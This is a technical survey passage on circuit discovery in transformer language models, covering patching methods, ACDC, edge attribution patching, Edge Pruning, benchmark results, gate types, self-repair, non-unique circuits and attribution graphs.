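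Researchers used path patching to test a standard account of induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Such a model predicts "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". On the standard account, a first-layer head records at each position which token came before it. The second-layer induction head then looks for a position whose recorded token matches the current one and copies the token there. Across 100,000 stretches of web text, the paths that this account requires explained only 28.2% of the effect of the model's two induction heads, so the account described a real mechanism but only a small part of what these heads did. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, which carry information about the token at their own position, raised the share explained to 48.6%. Allowing matches on up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. One head also copied tokens simply because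 they were likely to repeat, and adding the paths for this brought the total to 73.5%.

### Searching for circuits automatically

In ACDC's backward sweep, let G be the full model and H the graph that remains at some point. The algorithm removes an edge when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{without the edge}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one output distribution is from another and τ is the threshold. In 2023, this rule reduced GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges to 68 for the year-completion task.

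Each test depends on what the algorithm has already removed. Suppose we run it on the linear two-block example with a corrupted input of 0 and a threshold of 0.6, measuring error as the change in output instead of the KL divergence. Removing any one of the three edges into the output node causes an error of 1, so all three stay. Removing f→g moves the output to 1.5, an error of 0.5, so the algorithm removes that edge. Removing x→g then moves the output to 2. This raises the total error to 1, but the increase is only 0.5, so the algorithm removes this edge too. Removing x→f brings the output back to 1, so the algorithm also removes that edge. The remaining circuit matches the model's output exactly, but only the direct path still connects x to the output.

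The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of edges, which Bhaskar and colleagues call prohibitive for a model as large as CodeLlama-13B. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed a much cheaper method called edge attribution patching (EAP). It estimates the effect of changing an edge from its clean value $e_{\mathrm{clean}}$ to its corrupted value $e_{\mathrm{corr}}$ as

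$$(e_{\mathrm{corr}} - e_{\mathrm{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

where L is the score. The derivative gives the slope of the score at the clean value, and the formula assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to the corrupted value. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every edge. The algorithm then keeps the edges with the largest absolute values.

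In the linear example, EAP's estimates are exact. In the ReLU version, g has a slope of 1 at its clean input of 2, so EAP estimates that replacing f's contribution with 0 lowers the output by 1. The actual drop is 0.5, because g's output reaches 0 halfway through the change.

Syed and colleagues found errors of a similar size on a task of completing Python documentation. EAP scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by patching, and were on average about twice as large. Yet on two of three tasks, EAP came closer than ACDC to the circuits that researchers had found by hand. Ranking edges may not require accurate effect sizes, but the hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard, since they may include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. EAP fails with KL divergence as the score because the divergence is at its minimum when the model is intact, so every slope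 is zero.

A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give its score as

$$a_e = (e - e')^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e M\Big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

where e and e′ are the edge's clean and corrupted values, z and z′ are the embeddings of the two prompts, and M here is the model's score. In the ReLU example, this moves x and f together from 0 to 1. The block g is on for only the last quarter of the way, so with many steps x→g and f→g each score 0.25. Cutting either edge alone lowers the output by 0.5, and so does cutting both. EAP-IG has divided the joint effect between the two edges, which is reasonable, but its score is no longer the effect of cutting one edge.

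Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' own method, avoids scoring edges separately. It freezes the model's weights and gives each edge from j to i a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big]\Big)$$

where $y_j$ is a component's clean output and $\tilde{y}_j$ its corrupted one. Training adjusts all masks together to keep the output close to the full model's while removing as many edges as possible, and then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Masks on edges alone had trouble reaching very small circuits, so the researchers added masks that can switch off all of a node's outgoing edges at once.

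On a version of the Mary-and-John task with 30 sentence templates, the method needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method to build an equally faithful circuit. In CodeLlama-13B, about 0.04% of the edges were enough to match the model's performance on a logic task. The mask selects a set of edges that work well together, but it doesn't measure how much each edge contributes on its own.

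### Results on recent benchmarks

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, includes a competition in finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a later round with several new methods. Entrants supply circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The organizers normalize faithfulness so that a circuit with no edges scores 0 and the full model scores 1. They then plot it against circuit size. CPR is the area under this curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. These are the results on the Mary-and-John task:

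| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Patching each edge | – | – | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Ensemble of EAP variants and Edge Pruning | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
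| Selection by stable sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Several methods reproduce GPT-2's behaviour almost equally well on this task, so their CMD scores no longer distinguish them. Patching each edge, which measures its effect exactly, scores better than EAP-IG on CPR in GPT-2 but worse in Qwen-2.5. Scoring each edge accurately on its own doesn't guarantee a good circuit, because edges interact.

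A CPR above 1 means that the circuits outperform the full model on average, which they can do by leaving out parts that work against the correct answer. Outperforming the model makes the CMD worse. A series of circuits with a CPR of 2.43 must behave very differently from the model, so the ensemble's CMD of 0.03 must come from a different selection of edges. The best circuit therefore depends on whether the goal is to explain the model's success on a task or everything the model does, including what lowers its performance.

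The ranking also changes on other tasks. On hard science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.18, better than the 0.22 and 0.37 of two EAP-IG variants. The stable-sign method keeps only edges whose effect has the same sign across repeated resamplings of the data. It did well on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in the same model it scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

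A different kind of benchmark uses models trained to contain a known circuit. Tan and colleagues (2026) tested two methods on 16 such models. One is a graph neural network trained on other models' known circuits, and the other learns a mask from features of the model's weights. Each method was scored by the probability that it ranks a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit. The median scores were 0.946 and 0.950, respectively, competitive with ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. The models are partly artificial, so the methods may not do as well on an ordinary language model.

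Finding a circuit for one ordinary question is harder. Wu and Barez tested EAP-IG on multiple-choice astronomy questions in a Llama model with 386,713 edges. EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges to do better than random selection. A method that samples several candidate circuits found much smaller ones that EAP-IG had missed. With 1.3% of the edges, these recovered an average of about 60% of the model's performance on a question.

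### What an edge score is relative to

Each score compares one run with another, so it depends on the replacement value. If we replace f's output with 2 instead of 0 in the linear two-block example, the total, direct and indirect effects all change sign. If we replace it with 1, its normal value, they are all zero.

For a language model, the choice of corrupted input determines what the test measures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with a number in place of N. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of one head lowered this to 82.5%, and adding it to another head's input lowered it to 83.9%. When these heads instead received activations from a prompt with a different number, the figures were 88.0% and 88.3%. The researchers suggest that the heads help detect that a number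 is present, whatever its value. A graph based on noise would include these heads, while one based on swapping numbers could leave them out because it would show how the model uses the particular value.

Corrupted prompts aren't always the better choice. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two small transformers compiled from known programs. It recovered their circuits perfectly at any positive threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but poorly when it used activations from corrupted inputs. The large gap in the table between EAP with average activations and EAP with corrupted prompts should also be read with care, because the organizers tested all circuits with corrupted prompts, which favours methods that use the same replacements in their search.

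The measured effects also depend on the output metric. If we score the two-block example by the square of its output, the direct effect of replacing f's output with 0 is still −1, but the indirect effect becomes +1.25 and the total −0.75. The direct and indirect effects no longer add up to the total. In GPT-2 Small, some heads lower the score of the correct name in the Mary-and-John task. Conmy and colleagues did not recover these heads when they searched with the logit difference, and recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

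Even dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores can distort a result when that gap is small. On one marketing question, Wu and Barez's model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt, −0.16 on the corrupted one and 0.10 with a certain circuit. Under the usual formula, this circuit recovers 215% of the model's performance. Wu and Barez's own measure penalizes a circuit for missing the model's score in either direction, and gives this one 0.

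An edge's score is an average over a set of prompts, and the same edge can help on some and harm on others. A 1,000-edge circuit in GPT-2 Small for the whole Mary-and-John dataset recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance on that dataset. Circuits for single prompts recovered, on average, less than 50% of the model's performance on their own prompts. Wu and Barez attribute this gap partly to noise in the gradients, which averaging over many prompts reduces. A circuit for a dataset can therefore be more reliable than one for a single prompt, even if it doesn't exactly describe how the model handles any one prompt.

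### States that never occur in normal runs

In the two-block example, f always equals x in a normal run, so no input can produce x = 1 and f = 0. Patching a single edge moves the network even further from a normal run, because two components then receive different values from the same sender.

Such a state can activate parts of the network that normally do nothing. Suppose a third block read x and f separately and added (x − f)² to the output. In every normal run, it would add 0. If we replaced f's output with 0, the block would add 1, and the total effect of the replacement would change from −0.5 to +0.5. The patch would show a strong edge from f to a block that never contributes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

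Values from a similar prompt reduce this risk, because the model produces each of them in some run. Such prompts are harder to construct for images, where one can't just swap a word. For vision transformers, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026, *Seeing Through Circuits*) cut the object, such as a zebra, out of the picture and have another model fill the gap with plausible background. But the combination of clean and corrupted activations may still never occur in an ordinary run. Running the 68-edge circuit in GPT-2 Small, for example, means giving more than 99% of the edges corrupted values and the rest clean ones.

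Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that swapping numbers pointed to fewer heads than adding noise, possibly because swapping kept the activations closer to normal. But they note that we can't be sure which result better represents the true mechanism without knowing what that mechanism is.

### Causal claims under stated conditions

The measured effect is real even when the intervention puts the network in an unusual state. In the example with the extra block, replacing f's output with 0 raises the network's output. The network is deterministic, and the researcher changes only the chosen value, so no hidden common cause can explain the difference. Anyone given the prompt, the edge, its replacement value and the score can repeat the test and get the same result, apart from rounding.

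Measuring an edge by intervention is enough to distinguish the chain from the fork, which correlations could not do. The result also matters to anyone who plans to intervene on the network. Żukowska and colleagues, for example, use circuits to defend an image classifier against attacks that put misleading text in the picture, so they need to know what happens when they change an edge. But the measurement doesn't show that the edge has the same role when nobody intervenes, or that the effect would be similar on other prompts.

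Asiaee's proposal deals with the second of these problems, generalizing from a sample of tests. One first states which inputs D and which interventions Π the claim covers, and defines a score Y between 0 and 1. The claim is then about the average

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim D \times \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

where X is a random input and I a random intervention. Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when these look convincing, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often one checks.

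For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, Asiaee patched clean values for groups of 3 to 13 attention heads into corrupted runs. On average, each group recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the clean score. After 2,000 tests, a simple confidence interval had a margin of about 7 percentage points, while one that adapts to the variation in the data had a margin of about half a point. With the adaptive interval, it took 357 tests to establish at 95% confidence that the 13-head group recovers at least 95% of the clean score, and 840 to establish the same for the three-head group.

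The certificate covers only the stated interventions. In a separate experiment, Asiaee reduced a hidden layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256 and swapped some units' activations for those from another image. One reduced network agreed with the original on 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of a swap, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee also stresses that the method can't show whether the chosen score captures the mechanism of interest. A group of heads can have a certified recovery of 95% and still work differently from the circuit's description.

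Some edges will look strong by chance, so searching many edges for the strongest ones requires stricter confidence intervals. A simple correction, which Asiaee suggests, is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of candidate edges. If the number of tests is fixed in advance, estimating one edge's effect to within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence, takes 738 tests by the simplest formula. Correcting for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small raises this to about 2,800 tests per edge, or roughly 91 million in total.

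## Why can several circuit graphs fit the same behaviour?

The effect of cutting one edge can depend on what arrives along the others. An edge into a node shows that the node receives an input, but not whether that input is necessary, redundant or added to the rest. Because a plain graph leaves this out, circuits with different edges can reproduce a behaviour equally well.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

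Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. In their toy model, a node B receives inputs from A₁ and A₂. Each input is 0 if ablated. Otherwise it is 1, except that A₂ supplies 1.5 in the ADDER gate. If s is the sum of the inputs, B outputs:

| A₁ | A₂ | AND: ReLU(s − 1) | OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − s) | ADDER: ReLU(s) |
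|---|---|---|---|---|
| ablated | ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| present | ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ablated | present | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| present | present | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The block that computed ReLU(r − 1.5) in the earlier example is an AND gate, because x and f each supplied 1 and neither alone was enough to make the output positive.

Noising starts from the bottom row of the table and removes one input. Denoising starts from the top row and restores one:

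| Gate | Output when noising removes one input | Output when denoising restores one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 → 1.5 or 1 | 0 → 1 or 1.5 |

Noising one edge at a time finds both edges of an AND gate but neither edge of an OR gate. Denoising does the reverse, and both methods find the edges of an ADDER gate.

A search that prunes as it goes may find only part of an OR gate. ACDC might try removing input A₁ first and leave it out because the output doesn't change. Removing A₂, the only remaining input, would then change the output, so ACDC keeps it. If the search had started with A₂, it would have kept A₁ instead. Edge Pruning also keeps one of the two, depending on the initial values of its masks. EAP keeps neither, because an OR gate has a slope of zero when both inputs are present.

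A faithful circuit needs every AND edge and every ADDER edge, but only one edge from each OR gate. A model with ten two-input OR gates would therefore have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, smallest circuits, all equally faithful.

But each of these circuits is incomplete. If the circuit contains only A₂→B and we delete that edge from the full model, A₁ still switches B on. Chen and colleagues measure completeness by removing the circuit and checking how much the model's behaviour changes. The smallest complete circuit in this sense needs every OR edge and every ADDER edge, but only one edge from each AND gate.

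Real nodes won't always fit one of the three types. If B computed ReLU(s − 0.5) and each active input were 1, its output would be 0.5 with one input active and 1.5 with both. Noising one edge would change the output by 1 and denoising it would change the output by 0.5, so the label would depend on the threshold. The scheme also has no gate for exclusive-or, where either input alone switches the node on but both together switch it off.

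### Finding the gates in GPT-2 Small

To find gates in GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues ran each search with both noising and denoising. They labelled edges that only noising found as AND, edges that only denoising found as OR, and edges that both found as ADDER. To check the labels on the Mary-and-John task, they removed one or two edges into the same node, with 30 repetitions per node. Removing a second AND edge did little further damage, and removing a single OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

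They then compared combined circuits with ordinary noising circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit, so the combined circuits were more complete. The difference was largest for EAP. With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and with EAP they were more faithful. Circuits from denoising alone were the least faithful.

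Combining the two directions also made repeated searches more consistent. In 1,000-edge circuits for the Mary-and-John task, two runs disagreed on an average of about 90 fewer edges with Edge Pruning, 22 fewer with ACDC and 5 fewer with EAP.

The share of each gate type depended heavily on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EAP found far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges and few AND or OR edges. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output.

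These shares are weak evidence about the model because the researchers aim for noising and denoising circuits of equal size. When the sizes are equal, the number of edges found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising, for any model.

Earlier manual work had assigned roles to GPT-2 Small's attention heads, and these roles give some independent support for the gates. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. For instance, induction heads needed input both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that record the previous token. OR gates mostly collected edges from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one later head, so the edges of an OR gate may be interchangeable copies.

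### Self-repair and preemption

In an OR gate, both inputs are present in a normal run, but other backups become active only when something else fails. *Interpretability in the Wild* found backup attention heads of this kind in GPT-2 Small in 2022. When the researchers ablated the heads that normally copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that had been largely inactive took over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar pattern, in which ablating an important attention head or layer leads another component to compensate. They called this the Hydra effect, and the general name for it is self-repair.

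In a simple example, a prompt supplies x, the main component computes P = x, a backup computes Q = ReLU(x − P), and the output is P + Q. When x = 1, P is 1, Q is 0 and the output is 1. If we ablate P by setting it to 0, Q becomes 1 and the output stays at 1. Ablating Q alone also changes nothing, because Q is already 0. Ablating one component at a time therefore shows no effect from either. If we hold Q at 0 while ablating P, the output falls from 1 to 0, a direct effect of −1.

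Philosophers use the term "preemption" for cases where one cause produces an effect and stops a backup cause from producing it. For example, one stone might break a window just before a second would have hit it. The first stone broke the window, although the window would have broken without it. Aaron Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that testing whether the output would have changed can miss real causes in neural networks for this sort of reason.

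Denoising works better on this example. If x is 0 in the corrupted run, P and Q are both 0. Restoring P's clean value raises the output to 1, while restoring Q's clean value of 0 changes nothing. So denoising correctly identifies P as the component that produces the output in a clean run, but the resulting circuit leaves out the backup, Q.

A model can also compensate without a dedicated backup, because ablating a head stops any later erasure of its output and usually shrinks the normalisation divisor.

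In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of cutting three edges in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task. The edges form a path from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of a head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output. Cutting any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names.

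The path alone can't explain this, because cutting one edge already blocks the path. The edges presumably interact with other routes through the model. Whatever the explanation, testing these edges one at a time would make them all seem unimportant.

### Effects that don't carry along a path

Mueller also warns that causal effects in a network aren't generally transitive. A may affect B and B may affect C, while A has no effect on C.

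For example, suppose B = A + D and C is the smaller of B and 1. If A and D are both 1, B is 2 and C is 1. Setting A to 0 lowers B to 1, and setting B to 0 lowers C to 0, so both edges on the path from A to B to C have an effect. But setting A to 0 leaves C at 1, because C falls only when B drops below 1.

This is an OR gate spread over two nodes. A search that scores edges by their effect on the next node would keep A→B, while one that scores them by their effect on C would drop it. The two searches return different graphs even though both measurements are correct.

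### Twenty circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues used GPT-2 Small to test how different two working circuits can be. They searched for what they call sheaves, which are circuits that must perform the task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

For the Mary-and-John task, the researchers found two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the correct name higher on every prompt. The two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges that appeared in either. They call this close to chance, though random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many. On grammar and Python documentation tasks, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and all the sheaves had accuracies above 91%.

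The researchers conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active in normal runs, rather than one being a backup for another, but their removal test makes this doubtful. Removing the first sheaf left the model with only 46% accuracy, although it removed just 96 of the second sheaf's edges. If the sheaves worked like the inputs of an OR gate, the second should have kept the answers correct. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or edges outside the second sheaf interfere with it. Two subgraphs can therefore each perform a task in isolation without being independent mechanisms in the full model.

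#### Is there a common core?

Twenty runs of the penalised search produced sheaves that averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen, Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core.

But 20 random selections of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 shared edges performed the task with over 90% accuracy on their own. They included the three-edge path described above, which reached 86.7% by itself. When the researchers excluded all three edges, their search found no sheaf with accuracy above 80% for the whole task. When they also split the prompts by the order of the names, it found sparse, working sheaves for each type, so neither type requires the three edges, though they are hard to replace when one sheaf must handle both.

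This tiny circuit probably doesn't solve the task the way the full model does. It has no edges into the head's queries or keys, so the content of the prompt can't affect where the head attends. The head presumably averages over all tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* classified this head as one that lowers the scores of names it attends to. Since "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, averaging would lower John's score more, and the circuit would pick Mary just by counting names.

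#### Why so many subgraphs work

Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why such alternatives should be common. Suppose five edges add 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the right answer's score lead over the wrong one, and a total of 5 is enough for the right answer. The fifth edge alone reaches this total, as do the first and fourth together and the second and third together. These three circuits share no edges. A large model has so many possible subsets of edges that many must give nearly the same total. The proof assumes that contributions add up approximately linearly and that the model's choice has some margin for error.

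Fewer circuits fit when the behaviour is defined more strictly. When Edge Pruning circuits had to match only the answer to the Mary-and-John task, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 34%. Some of the variety therefore comes from requiring circuits to reproduce very little of the model's output.

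The search itself can also produce different circuits. When researchers changed only the order in which ACDC tested heads within each layer, the resulting circuits for the Mary-and-John task averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run.

### Circuits that change with the sample or method

Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a relevance signal passed backwards through the layers. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

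Much of the similarity between the circuits for different tasks came from general-purpose components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2, circuits with sparse-autoencoder features as nodes were similar to neuron circuits in that they were specific to their tasks but varied a great deal between prompts.

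In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) traced some of this variation to individual edges. They used patching to measure each edge's exact effect on each prompt in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds its own noise to real differences between prompts.

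To find out how this affects whole circuits, they created 100 new datasets for each task by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard similarity between pairs of circuits was 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.80.

Changing the search settings can also change the circuit, even when the dataset is fixed. For the year-completion task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one setting gave a circuit with 10 edges and another gave one with 28. The two circuits shared only three edges, although each circuit's answer differed from the model's on about 20% of prompts.

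The results for the Mary-and-John task in the same model are less informative. No circuit had more than 12 edges, and each disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Differences between such poor circuits show that the search is unreliable, not that the behaviour has several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues similarly distinguish instability, which may shrink with more data or better estimates, from true non-uniqueness, which would remain even with unlimited data.

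#### Tests of published circuits

In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed three strict tests for circuits:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

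Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. Of four circuits from trained transformers, an induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and the circuits for Mary-and-John and year completion failed all three.

Removing about half the edges from the year-completion circuit, or about 20% from the Mary-and-John circuit, did not make it less faithful. Even so, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. They clearly captured something about the behaviour, but other subgraphs would have fit it equally well.

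Interventions may fail to distinguish between alternative circuit graphs. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* scores circuits in a toy network on four tests. Each test patches either the circuit or everything outside it, with either clean or corrupted values, and measures whether the network produces the clean output. One set of nodes scored best when the patches changed the part outside the circuit. But all the versions of this circuit with different edges had identical scores on all four tests. Some of these versions didn't contain one another, so one couldn't choose the smallest just by removing edges from a larger one. This is a single toy example with four inputs, but it shows that these tests don't always identify a circuit's edges.

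### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers usually explain what the parts of a circuit compute. They can test this explanation with causal abstraction, which matches the variables of a proposed algorithm to parts of the network. They replace a variable's value with the value it takes on another input, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. The share of cases in which they do is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

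A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often apply an invertible map to a layer's activations. They then replace some of the resulting coordinates and apply the inverse map to recover activations. Most studies use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations in each hidden layer. Another is that the rest of the network can still produce every possible output from that layer.

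The activations then roughly identify the input. A flexible enough map can use them to work out what value the algorithm's variable should have, and put that value in a separate coordinate. When a researcher changes the coordinate, the inverse map can choose activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, so the map is carrying out the algorithm whether or not the network does.

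Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to reach 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task with untrained, randomly initialised language models. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't solve the task. A perfect score with an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

### Narrowing the choice

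Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result but may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex to let the map be. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network gives a useful baseline for judging how well it works on the trained one. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so the map's complexity may be informative.

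Patching in both directions handles OR gates by keeping all their edges instead of an arbitrary one. It can't remove every alternative circuit, since many different sums may produce the same answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to argue that the combined circuits are better, because they are usually no more faithful than ordinary ones.

Another option is to report a family of circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and publishing the average similarity between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if this average is above 0.8, though their own average was 0.56. They also suggest that future methods could return a probability distribution over graphs. For an OR gate, a probability for each edge wouldn't be enough, because if a search keeps each of two edges half the time but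 never both, the separate probabilities don't show that the edges are alternatives.

Edge overlap can also exaggerate how much two circuits differ. Two circuits that keep different induction heads from the same OR gate have different edges but may carry out the same computation. Comparing the roles of their parts would reveal the similarity.

When two circuits seem to compute different things, testing the model on prompts where they should disagree can help show which circuit describes it better. For example, if the three-edge circuit counts names, it should lose its preference for Mary when a prompt mentions Mary and John twice each. If the full model still reliably chose Mary on such prompts, it couldn't be relying only on counting names.

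## What do the edges of an attribution graph measure?

Patching changes a network and measures the effect. Another approach takes the values from one ordinary run of the unchanged network and assigns each edge a share of the value at the node it enters. This approach needs no corrupted prompt and far less computation, but the size of an edge depends on the rule used to divide the values.

### Graphs named after flow

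An early rule used attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, drew a graph with one node for each token position in each layer. They averaged the attention weights over the heads of a layer and gave the residual connection the same total weight as attention:

$$A = 0.5\,W_{\mathrm{att}} + 0.5\,I$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{att}}$ holds the averaged attention weights, and the identity matrix $I$ connects each position to itself. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products. Attention flow treats each weight as a capacity and finds the maximum flow between two nodes.

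Suppose a model has two layers and the text has two tokens. In both layers, the second position attends to the first with weight 0.6 and to itself with weight 0.4, while the first attends only to itself. With the residual connection included, the edges into the second position have weights 0.3 and 0.7. The first token can reach the top of the second position by crossing over in the first layer (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21) or in the second (1 × 0.3 = 0.3), so its rollout is 0.51. Flow treats the weights as capacities, so each path carries only as much as its smallest weight. That is 0.3 for both paths, which gives the first token a total flow of 0.6. The second token gets 0.49 from rollout and 0.7 from flow. Unlike the rollout values, the flow values don't add up to 1, because each token's flow is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every edge available.

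Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one input token at a time and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In a sentiment classifier, they compared the weights with gradients instead, and no method's correlation was above 0.14.

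An attention weight shows where a head takes its input from, but not what it copies. A head can attend strongly to a token and add almost nothing to the residual stream. The graph also leaves out what the MLPs do. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but defines "information flow" as flow in the rollout calculation, not in the model's actual hidden states.

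Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, based their edge weights on the vectors that components add to the stream. Each node is a sum of vectors, and each incoming edge is one of them. They compare a vector z with the sum y using

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z - y\|_1,\; 0\big)$$

where the bars denote the sum of absolute entries. The edge's weight is its proximity divided by the total for all edges into the node. Their algorithm starts at the final state and works backwards, keeping edges above a threshold.

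This rule gives no weight to some vectors that reduce the sum. For example, 3 and −1 add up to 2, and their proximities are 1 and 0. The first edge therefore gets all the weight, although the sum would be 3 without the second vector. As a result, a component that erases part of another's output can be missing from the graph.

The method took 5 seconds on 50 Mary-and-John prompts, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. In GPT-2 Small, the method found mostly the same heads as patching, along with several that were active on nearly every prompt.

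On the year-completion task, the heads that patching had identified were about as important when the first year ended in 01 as when it ended in a higher number, but less important when it ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its result depends on the contrast the researcher picks. But a head can contribute equally to two prompts while writing different content in each. Patching would detect that difference, but a weight based on proximity might not reflect it.

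### Building the local replacement model

The attribution graphs that Anthropic published in 2025 have features as nodes and signed contributions as edges. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Its features $a^\ell$ at layer ℓ, and its imitation $\hat{y}^\ell$ of that layer's MLP output, are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

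where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream. The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines what each feature responds to, and the decoder $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ what it adds to each MLP output. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared error of the imitation and penalises active features.

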